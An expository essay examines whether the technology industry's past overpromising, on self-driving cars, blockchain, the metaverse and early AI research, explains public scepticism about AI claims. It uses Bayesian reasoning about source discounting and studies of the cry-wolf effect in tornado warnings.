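# Public scepticism about technology hype and how it affects belief in claims about AI

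## What technology hype is and what people doubt about AI

Hype is publicity that raises expectations of a technology beyond what the evidence supports. Companies produce much of it, at product launches and in executive interviews, but scientists, universities, investors and journalists do too. Artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through waves of hype since the 1950s. In *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs*, Markelius, Wright and colleagues (2024) judged the wave around ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, to be the largest yet, and scepticism has grown alongside it.

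Many observers think people are sceptical about AI because technology companies promised a great deal about cryptocurrency, virtual worlds and self-driving cars, and often delivered little. If that explanation is correct, people now disbelieve accurate claims about AI as well as inflated ones. Testing it requires clear definitions, because people use "hype" for several different faults and "scepticism about AI" for several largely unrelated beliefs.

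### Hype, optimism, error and fraud

Researchers disagree about what hype is. Markelius and colleagues define AI hype as a worldwide fixation on AI, and deliberately leave open whether the attention is out of proportion to what the technology can do. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) use the philosopher Adriana Placani's definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Placani's definition is more useful for a question about belief because anyone can check an inflated claim against the evidence, which isn't possible with a fixation.

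In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2020), the philosopher Kristen Intemann defines hype as exaggerating a technology's benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions the evidence doesn't support. This can happen without anyone lying. Her example is a 2016 Washington Post story. According to its headline, a stem-cell experiment had "stunned" Stanford researchers and helped a stroke patient walk. The article mentioned that the trial had eighteen patients and that the researchers had designed it to test safety, not effectiveness. Six of the eighteen suffered serious adverse effects, yet the coverage stressed how safe the procedure was, and most readers would have concluded that the treatment worked, although nobody had yet shown this.

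A single word can do the same. LaCroix and colleagues discuss "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers who popularised the technique left open whether the model was really reasoning, but used the phrase "elicits reasoning" in their paper's title. Newspaper readers know only the ordinary meaning of "reasoning", not the narrow technical sense in which specialists can read it.

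Honest optimism is hard to separate from hype because all talk about a technology's future goes beyond the data, as Intemann accepts. A scientist who dwells on possible benefits in a grant proposal also goes beyond the data, but she is writing for experts who can check her reasoning. An honest optimist believes the forecast and presents it as a forecast. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in the field's early decades that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong about the date, but because he gave one, people could check his forecast against it. Intemann counts unintentional exaggeration as hype, so even a sincere forecast like Simon's could have become hype if its audience took it for a finding.

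Error is a misjudgement that often harms the person who makes it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced 700 workers with an AI chatbot, saw customer satisfaction fall and went back to hiring people. In *The AI hype is just like the blockchain frenzy*, republished by Asia Times, the marketing lecturer Gediminas Lipnickas (2025) presents this as a case of hype. It was partly hype, since Klarna advertised how many queries the chatbot could handle. But Klarna presumably also believed the chatbot could do the job, because it used it for its own customer service.

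A claim is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false. Theranos, a company that offered to run many medical tests on one drop of blood, fabricated claims about what its equipment could do. Some writers call this hype, but Intemann objects that the label is too mild, because there are already rules against fabrication, whereas an exaggerated press release about sound research may not break any.

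In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT's publicity spread, Jascha Bareis (2026) argues that the people who drive hype are indifferent to the truth and so mostly do not lie, because a liar has to keep track of it. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of "bullshit". It may well describe some executives, but it is a poor test because outsiders cannot observe indifference. They can, however, compare an announcement with the evidence behind it.

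Even that comparison involves a judgement about stakes. In 2020 several heads of government praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, based on studies with fewer than forty patients each. The same evidence might have justified a hopeful remark from one researcher to another, but the leaders were advising whole populations, and their praise contributed to a shortage for people with lupus, who needed the drug. People who agree on every fact about a product can therefore still disagree about whether its launch was hype.

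Intemann distinguishes hype from alarmism, the exaggeration of risks. AI companies make the two hard to tell apart, because a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. The writer Cory Doctorow was early to voice this suspicion, in *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* (2023), a post on his blog Pluralistic.

### Four doubts about AI

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a particular thing, or will be able to by some date. Capability doubt is disbelief in such a claim. Late 2026 has brought many of these claims. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person as long as 27 hours. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof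 of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). But *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) found that when models had to be right consistently, the five best tested averaged only 86% on questions that people find easy.

Much apparent disbelief in AI is about something other than what AI can do. Suppose a company announces an AI bookkeeper. The company says that the program closes a small firm's monthly accounts without supervision for $300 a month, that most small firms will use one within two years, and that it will never sell or share its clients' records.

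A bakery owner reads this and does not believe that any program can interpret her suppliers' handwritten invoices. This is capability doubt, and it is her only doubt. She thinks the price would be fair for a program that worked, believes the company is sincere, and expects a competitor to solve the problem well within the two years.

People can accept that an AI product works and still doubt that it is worth the price. For example, a garage owner might try an AI bookkeeping program for a month, find his accounts in perfect order, and cancel because his nephew does the books for less.

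An accountant accepts the program and the price. But she has watched clients take ten years to give up paper, so she thinks the two-year forecast is absurd. She doubts that AI will change society that soon, and better test results would do little to change her mind.

Company distrust is disbelief that the firms building AI are honest or will act in the public interest, whatever their systems can do. For example, a restaurant owner may expect an AI program to work very well and spread fast, and for that reason not want the company behind it to have access to his records. An impressive demonstration would probably make him more wary.

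Real participants in the debate combine these views in similar ways. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, expects AI to transform the economy and thinks "we're also in a bubble" that will cost many people a lot of money, according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble*. His doubt is about the price investors are paying. In the London School of Economics' *Should you believe the AI hype?* (2026), three academics come closer to capability doubt, arguing that public talk about AI has gone beyond what its technical specifications warrant.

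In December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it is real and dangerous and those who think it "is fake and sucks". Benjamin Riley replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024) that the critics were far more diverse and proposed at least nine groups, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted. Max Read's early 2025 newsletter *The A.I. backlash backlash* includes a reply from a technology worker that supports Riley's point. The worker called AI fake, which seemed to place them in Newton's second group, but they had used a chatbot to choose clothes for an event, found it handy, and thought the technology was self-evidently real. They considered the industry fake and thought it could not justify its spending. If a pollster asked this person whether AI was overhyped, they would say yes, but the answer would not show whether they doubted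 what the technology can do.

### The broken-promises argument

The argument that past overpromising by the technology industry causes people to resist claims about AI today is the broken-promises argument. The software engineer Stephen Diehl, in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, gives it almost in full. A decade of disappointments, from cryptocurrency to the metaverse (a much-promoted virtual world) and the collapse of Theranos, had by his account used up the benefit of the doubt before AI arrived. The argument has four steps:

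1. The technology industry repeatedly promised more than it delivered.
2. People remember those promises and how they turned out.
3. People carry the lesson over to AI.
4. People therefore reject claims about AI that are true.

Any of these could be false, and each needs its own evidence. Testing the industry's record would mean collecting dated promises and checking what became of them, including the ones companies kept. Critics tend to leave those out; Diehl's list, for example, consists of failures and harms. Markelius and colleagues, who are also critical of hype, do cite personal computers, satellite navigation and smartphones as technologies that enthusiasts correctly forecast would spread everywhere.

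It is harder to show that people remember past technology hype than to assume it. NEXT, a technology conference, gave years of attention to blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which cryptocurrencies run. *What the blockchain hype cycle tells us about AI* (NEXT Conference, 2026) reviews that coverage and reports that after the crash the organisers published no post-mortem and simply stopped mentioning the subject. If enthusiasts dropped blockchain without comment, people who followed it less closely may never have noticed that any promises were broken. A survey could test this by asking people which technology promises they recall before mentioning AI.

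Some published comparisons of AI with blockchain apply the lessons of blockchain hype to AI. Lipnickas compares two companies whose shares rose after they associated themselves with a new technology. Long Island Iced Tea, a soft-drinks maker, renamed itself Long Blockchain in 2017, and its shares rose 400% although it had no blockchain product to sell. Shares in the media company BuzzFeed more than doubled in 2023 after it announced that AI would write its quizzes. Lipnickas concludes that companies are again rushing in too early, but he credits AI with "real, transformative potential" and expects it to find its proper uses in time.

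Doctorow's Pluralistic post starts from the same drinks company but reaches a different conclusion. He calls AI, like blockchain, a solution in search of a problem, and ChatGPT a sophisticated form of autocomplete, so he also uses the comparison to doubt what AI can do. He was writing in March 2023 about far weaker systems, but even then blockchain's history was evidence of how promoters and investors behave, not of what a language model can do. Some people who remember the earlier promises reject the comparison altogether. In a passage that Read quotes, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein told his audience of AI, "It's not web3". Web3 is the promoters' name for an internet rebuilt on blockchain. These three commentators show that people who remember the same hype can draw different conclusions about AI, but not how common each response is among the public.

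The last step, that people reject true claims, is the hardest to show. A researcher would need capability claims that are known to be true, a measure of who disbelieves them, and a way to tell whether they do so because they remember past promises. Experiments can supply part of this. For *The hype effect*, researchers randomly assigned 622 people in the United States to watch one of ten video segments about AI in self-driving cars or finance, which were exaggerated to different degrees, to measure how hype changes the credibility of scientists and journalists. Random assignment can isolate the effect of exaggeration. But credibility is a judgement about the messenger, so a viewer may trust a journalist less and still believe that the car can drive itself.

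In *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told The Atlantic that many Americans doubt they will be among AI's winners, judging by the past twenty years of technology. A person can doubt that they will gain from AI and still believe every claim companies make about what it can do, so this kind of distrust does not show that people doubt those claims.

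Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offered a similar explanation in August 2026. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, he called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that had been developing for decades. He had an interest in saying so, because he was responding to the claim that AI leaders, including him, were to blame for talking so much about risk. He said most people find it deceptive when companies say that AI will cure cancer. AI has not done so, and Amodei conceded in the same statement that companies including his own had yet to deliver on their big promises, so his example also does not show people rejecting a true claim.

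## Why technology companies overpromise and how their promises turned out

Technology companies need money years before they have a product to sell, so they raise it by describing the future product. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study the effects of such descriptions. In *Promising technology*, a doctoral thesis that helped found the field, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. One of his cases was high-definition television. Once enough people accept that it is coming, an electronics firm can no longer just explore the idea, because its competitors are already building sets.

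*Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes what van Lente named the promise-requirement cycle. A general promise wins attention and money. Backers turn it into specific targets, developers work towards those targets, and the results shape the next promise.

### How one promise leads to a larger one

In November 2017 General Motors (GM), which had bought the self-driving car company Cruise in 2016, told investors that it expected to launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019. Six months later a fund run by the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. SoftBank paid $900 million at once and held back the other $1.35 billion until Cruise's cars were ready for commercial service, so most of the money depended on Cruise delivering what GM had forecast.

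Investment also attracts competitors. Ford and the taxi-app company Lyft had named 2021 as their own year for self-driving taxis, and an executive who told investors that the problem would take until 2030 to solve would have seemed to be running a slower company. Giving an honest date therefore puts a company at a disadvantage once competitors have given optimistic ones, even if nobody in the industry privately believes them.

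Cruise postponed its launch in July 2019. By then it had to justify thousands of dollars of investors' and partners' money for every ride it had given, and a small taxi service in one city would not have done so. In October 2021 GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Justin Hendrix (2026) sees the same loop in AI, writing in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that the investment now going into the technology "both requires this kind of hype and causes it to compound".

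SoftBank, however, sold its stake to GM for $2.1 billion in March 2022, before the business failed, and received more than twice what it had invested. People who make promises can profit in the same way, because they can be paid years before anyone knows whether they kept their promises.

Suppose a founder can raise $20 million with a cautious forecast or $100 million with a bold one that has an 80% chance of proving false. The bold forecast pays on average when the extra money is greater than the chance of failure multiplied by what failure would cost her. Here the extra money is $80 million, so she gains by exaggerating unless failure would cost her more than $100 million.

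When a technology fails, its promoters' reputations rarely suffer, and much of the damage falls on other people. Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that promoters blame too little money, too much legislation or a society that was not ready, and nobody examines their credibility. In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), which draws on biotechnology, Nik Brown and Mike Michael report that failed expectations have badly hurt the reputations of whole professions and industries. A founder who overpromises can therefore keep the money she raised while her more careful competitors share the loss of trust.

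There is a case for letting companies overpromise. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats expectations as productive because they guide research, make it legitimate and bring in investment. Nobody can prove that a new technology works at scale until somebody pays to build it at scale. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) similarly argues that describing a future prompts the investments that bring it into the present. But this argument justifies optimism better than it justifies false dates. An investor who knew the real odds might still have backed Cruise, on different terms.

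Promoters may also have less freedom to overpromise than they used to. In *Hype Not Noise* and the book it introduces, *After Hype* (2026), Pollock and Williams argue that industry analysts, who advise companies on what technology to buy, now question promises and rank the firms that make them. Consultants coach start-ups to avoid phrases such as "game changer" and "we have no competitors" in front of analysts, who take them as a bad sign. This scrutiny mainly applies to business software. Pollock and Williams accept that unchecked hype still thrives elsewhere, and executives speaking to the public on a stage or a podcast don't have to answer analysts' questions.

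### AI research from 1954 to the 1980s

*Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Bruce Buchanan, an early AI researcher, who called the history of AI one of "fantasies, possibilities, demonstrations, and promises". Promises often followed demonstrations. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in five years, perhaps three. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and the government largely stopped paying for it.

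Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Computers eventually did both, about thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s, in 1996.

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill compared what researchers had hoped for around 1960 with what they had produced, and found that no part of the field had made the impact they had promised. One reason he gave was that programs that searched through possibilities did well on small puzzles but were useless on realistic problems, because the number of combinations grew so quickly with the size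 of the problem. He thought industrial automation and computer models of the brain were worth supporting, and aimed his criticism at the general-purpose robots meant to connect the two. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, replied that Lighthill had left out the field's main purpose, which was to study intelligence itself, whether in brains or machines. Funders sided with Lighthill, and serious AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities.

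The second round involved more companies. In the early 1980s, firms sold expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Some of these programs worked, including one that configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan began a ten-year project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and hold a conversation, and the US Defense Department responded with its own programme in 1983. In 1984, the prominent researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned colleagues that disappointment would bring an "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become as good and cheaper, and the Defense Department's research agency cut its AI budget that year. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing a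 machine that could converse.

These episodes support the claim that people have oversold AI for a long time. They are weaker evidence about the technology industry, because most of the early promises came from academics with government grants, and few people outside the field are likely to have followed them closely.

### Blockchain and the metaverse

In 2017, according to AuManufacturing, promoters expected blockchain to transform every industry. That promise is too vague to check, but some companies made specific ones. In December 2017, the Australian Securities Exchange announced that it would replace its system for settling share trades with one based on blockchain, and it later aimed to switch over around the end of 2020. It moved the date several times, then abandoned the project in November 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. In January 2018, IBM and the shipping company Maersk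 announced a joint blockchain venture, which became TradeLens, a system for tracking the world's cargo. They announced its closure in November 2022, saying they had not won the cooperation they needed from the rest of the industry.

Both projects had more basic problems than missed deadlines. The exchange already had a working system, and TradeLens could succeed only if Maersk's competitors joined it. Blockchain has been more useful for moving money, though that is far from being useful in every industry. Stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, were worth about $300 billion in total by late 2025.

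Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within ten years. Those ten years don't end until 2031, but Meta's virtual-reality division lost more than $70 billion from 2021 to 2025, and in January 2026 Meta laid off about a tenth of the division's staff.

The research firm Gartner made a bolder forecast in February 2022, predicting that a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in a metaverse by 2026. A generous assessment would count Roblox, an online world of games that is popular with children and older than the metaverse boom. Roblox had about 150 million daily users in late 2025, under 2% of the world's population.

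### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the clearest record, because companies gave dates and numbers.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of fully self-driving cars working as taxis in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving company, in October 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
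| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| Waymo, Google's sister company, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small service in Austin, Texas, from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

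Every company in the table missed its date, and by 2022 anyone following the subject had good reason to think the whole idea was hype. But Waymo gave about 15 million rides in 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat, and by February 2026 it was operating in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu reported in October 2025 that its driverless taxis were giving 250,000 rides a week. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without an employee on board.

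Waymo has fulfilled only part of its promise. It provides 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day, which is 6% of the million a day it had talked about for the early 2020s. But it did fulfil its promise that a car could carry paying passengers through a city without a driver, which many people had doubted more than the number of rides. A list of missed deadlines groups Waymo with TradeLens, even though TradeLens was wrong about more than timing.

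### Which promises people count

Broken promises are easy to list because people remember failures as hype. When a technology succeeds, as the internet did, people stop seeing its early promises as promises and treat them as part of its history. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, an August 2024 article in The Economist, reports that futurologists of the 1990s expected everyone to do all their shopping online within a couple of years. The stock market crashed in 2000, and 135 large internet companies failed. In 2025 Americans still did only about a sixth of their retail spending online. The forecast is still false if taken literally, but hardly anyone counts the internet among the technology industry's broken promises.

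Some promises came true on schedule. When Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone in January 2007, he said Apple aimed to sell 10 million in 2008, and Apple passed that figure in October 2008. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo started carrying members of the public around Phoenix in April 2017, with an employee behind the wheel. Brin's prediction just about came true, but it is much less well known than Musk's promise of a million robotaxis.

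The cases above have the same bias, since blockchain and the metaverse are included because they disappointed people. A fair test would start from a list of promising technologies made before the results were known. Gartner has published such a list almost every year since 1995.

### The Gartner hype cycle

Each year, Gartner's analysts decide where to place dozens of technologies on a curve that shows how expectations of a new technology change over time. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the firm, drew the curve in 1995 and divided it into five stages. A "technology trigger", such as a breakthrough or a striking demonstration, starts the publicity. Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early projects fail. Companies then learn what the technology is good for, on the "slope of enlightenment", and it reaches a "plateau of productivity"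 when ordinary businesses use it.

Fenn told Pollock and Williams that she first meant the chart as an "adopter beware" message, but companies can also use it to excuse failure. If every important technology passes through a trough, a company whose product has disappointed people can present that as a stage on the way to success. According to The Economist, technologists in Silicon Valley answered doubts about AI this way in 2024.

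The hype cycle can excuse overpromising only if technologies actually follow it. Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed Gartner's charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart included object-oriented programming, which is now commonplace, and "emergent computing", which has disappeared. It also included speech recognition, which seemed almost ready but took decades longer. Mullany thought that only a handful of the more than 200 technologies Gartner had charted appeared early and then moved along the curve more or less as drawn. His firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well".

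Extending Mullany's work with more data, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the hype cycle from excitement through despair to widespread use. Six in ten of those that fall into the cycle's trough of disillusionment never recover. A company that cites the cycle to reassure investors that its technology will recover is therefore more likely than not to be wrong. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* also acknowledges that some technologies never leave the trough.

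Academic studies of whether technologies follow the hype cycle have had mixed results. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies with the model. But *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study of 151 emerging technologies by Jari Kaivo-oja, who concluded that most follow the general pattern. *Modeling Hype* (2026) describes a simulation in which media attention amplifies expectations and produces the overshoot by itself. The simulation makes the curve plausible but doesn't show how often real technologies follow it.

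Part of the disagreement arises because expectations have no agreed unit of measurement, so each researcher has to judge whether a technology had a peak or a trough. Mullany counted cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that had followed the curve. The Economist held that cloud computing had risen steadily, without euphoria or a bust, and that 3D printing had crashed and not recovered. Since they disagreed about cloud computing while reading the same charts, neither "a fifth" nor "most" deserves much confidence.

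Gartner's list isn't neutral either. Its analysts choose technologies that interest their clients, so they can be late to include important ones. David Gerard, a longtime critic of blockchain, points out that the smartphone first appeared on the chart in 2006, never having been at the peak. Technologies also disappear from one year's chart to the next without explanation, and a count that omits them will make the record look better than it was.

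Gartner's charts show that a period of hype is a poor predictor of how a technology will turn out. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* reported that in June 2024 Gartner placed generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, just past the peak of hype. In its 2026 chart for AI, Gartner notes that buyers now worry less about what the models can do than about whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

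### What businesses expected from AI and what they got

Most of these promises came from sellers. Buyers also make forecasts, and the ones they give in a confidential government survey don't help anyone raise money. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to use it in six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared the two answers for 2023 to 2026. They found that businesses first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and most recently at about the expected rate.

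In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that forecasts came within two percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied widely between industries. A two-point error is small when a fifth of businesses use AI, but it was large in 2024, when only about 5% did.

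One would expect the early error if hype had misled buyers as well as investors. But it was brief, and for a while businesses underestimated how much AI they would use. It is also much easier to forecast six months ahead than the five or ten years in a typical company promise, and a business can make its own forecast come true by buying a subscription.

Using AI does not necessarily bring the benefits that companies expect. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons that early adopters gave in a 2019 survey for using AI, such as automating work or offering new products, with later changes in their industries' output, labour and productivity. They often found no clear link, although AI use was associated with higher spending on research and development. Because their data cover whole industries, the many firms that had not adopted AI could easily mask gains at a few successful ones.

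In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives at over 80% of firms reported that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The same firms predicted that AI would raise their productivity by 1.4% and cut their employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while their employees expected it to add jobs. Neither forecast can be checked until about 2029.

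## How broken promises change belief in the next claim

A person who remembers the missed robotaxi dates has good reason to trust the next technology announcement less. But that doesn't mean hearing it should lower her estimate of the chance that the product will work. A short calculation shows how different these two reactions are.

### Bayes' rule and a company that exaggerates

Bayes' rule gives the belief a person should hold after receiving new evidence. In its odds form it is:

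posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a shop owner thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI program can do a small firm's accounts without supervision. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The program's maker then announces that it can. She thinks the company would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. Her new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.

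Other kinds of evidence would move her by very different amounts:

| Evidence | How likely if the claim is true | How likely if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Her belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement by this company | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Announcement by a careful source | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| This company's announcement plus a pass in an independent test (90% and 10%) | 81% | 6% | 13.5 | 77% |
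| Announcement by a company that would make it either way | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Announcement by a company that makes it more often when it is false | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 14% |

The 77% figure assumes the tester worked without the company's help. A tester who only watched the company's demonstration could be fooled by the same trick as everyone else, so multiplying the two ratios would count one piece of evidence twice.

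If a company would make the announcement equally often whether or not its claim was true, belief in the claim stays at 20%. People who dismiss a launch with "they always say that" are describing this case. They are right to ignore the announcement, but it gives them no evidence against the product.

Belief should fall below 20% only if the announcement is more common when the claim is false than when it is true. This can happen because a company with a working program can let customers try it, while a company without one may have nothing to show investors except an announcement.

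These figures treat the company's habits as known, but in practice people have to infer them. Source discounting means giving a statement less weight because of the speaker's record or interests. Suppose a careful company would announce a false claim 10% of the time and a loose one 60% of the time, while either would announce a true claim 90% of the time. If the shop owner at first thinks the company is equally likely to be careful or loose, an announcement raises her belief in the claim from 20% to 39%. After one announcement proves false, she is 86% sure that the company is loose, and its next announcement raises her belief only to 30%. After two false announcements, the figure is 28%. Further false announcements can't lower it below 27%, so on these assumptions the first broken promise causes most of the fall in belief.

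Discounting claims does harm when they are true. If the program works, a careful company could have raised the shop owner's belief that it does to 69%, while the loose company leaves her at 27%. She was doubtful before the company said anything, and a good independent test would change her mind, though to the company she looks like someone who rejects a true claim because of old hype.

A poor record can also lower the probability people start from. Someone who watched Ford, Lyft and Tesla miss their deadlines for self-driving cars has learned that the technology is harder to build than companies expected, and might reasonably give the next forecast a 10% chance instead of 20%. The lesson applies more to deadlines than to whether a technology will ever work, since Waymo was also late but now runs a driverless taxi service.

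Counting broken promises is not enough to work out the right discount. In the shop owner's example, 73% of the company's announcements would turn out to be false. About three in four American tornado warnings are also false alarms (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*), yet a tornado warning is much better evidence. Suppose the chance of a tornado on a stormy afternoon is 1%. A warning that is right one time in four raises it to 25%, which multiplies the odds by 33, whereas the company's announcement multiplies them by 1.5. The warning is better evidence because forecasters issue none on nearly all the days when no tornado comes, and a count of false alarms leaves those days out.

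### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

People may not respond to a poor record in line with Bayes' rule. The closest well-studied case is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones proved false. Forecasters take this effect seriously. In 2012 the US National Weather Service told people in the path of Hurricane Sandy to err on the side of caution if they thought the storm was overhyped (Mackie, 2023, *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*). Tornado warnings are convenient for research because the Weather Service records each one and whether a tornado followed.

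In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (a typical difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

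Deaths are an indirect measure, because they don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. Trainor and colleagues therefore telephoned 804 people soon after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People were less likely to have taken shelter in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio, and each extra percentage point was associated with about 5% lower odds.

Most of the people in these studies had not noticed the false alarms, which counts against the obvious explanation that people notice them and lose patience. When Trainor and colleagues asked interviewees to rate how often false alarms happened in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had false-alarm ratios above 50%. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found the same thing in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in twelve south-eastern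 states. On average, respondents estimated the false-alarm ratio at 39%, but the actual figure for their counties was about 87%. Respondents' estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios, and almost a third of respondents lived in counties where no tornado had followed any warning in five years.

One reason may be that nobody tells the public afterwards that a warning was false. Technology promises are also often dropped without a public review of what went wrong, as when the NEXT conference stopped mentioning blockchain.

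Lim and colleagues also found no cry-wolf effect. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting, with the odds just under 1% higher for each extra point in their estimate. The researchers concluded that forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a warning should issue it.

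For *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions in September 2012 and matched their answers to the Weather Service's archives (the survey is also described in Ripberger and colleagues, 2013). People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. Respondents' impressions of accuracy partly reflected the real record, but also their knowledge and background.

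Surveys can't show whether false alarms cause distrust, because people who already distrust forecasters may remember more of their mistakes. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, people who trusted their local forecasters did report fewer false alarms. An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the false-alarm rate themselves.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 psychology students played the part of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Most players received advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt. Salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%, because a 20% chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $1,000.

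When the program recommended salt at any chance of 10% or more, 38 of its 56 recommendations were false alarms, compared with 29 of 45 at the sensible 20% threshold. The nine extra false alarms made players less likely to follow the advice and worsened their decisions. The researchers called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

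People may have been right to ignore some of the program's advice. A program that recommends salt almost every night gives little information about the risk on any particular night, just as an announcement gives little information if the company would have made it whether or not it was true. Spending $1,000 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $5,000 is also a bad bargain, since the expected loss is only $500.

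Cutting false alarms helped only up to a point. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), reports on a version of the program that recommended salt only when the chance of freezing reached 40%. It raised just eight false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Players said they trusted this version as much as any other but followed its advice least, so a survey asking only about trust would have misrepresented their behaviour.

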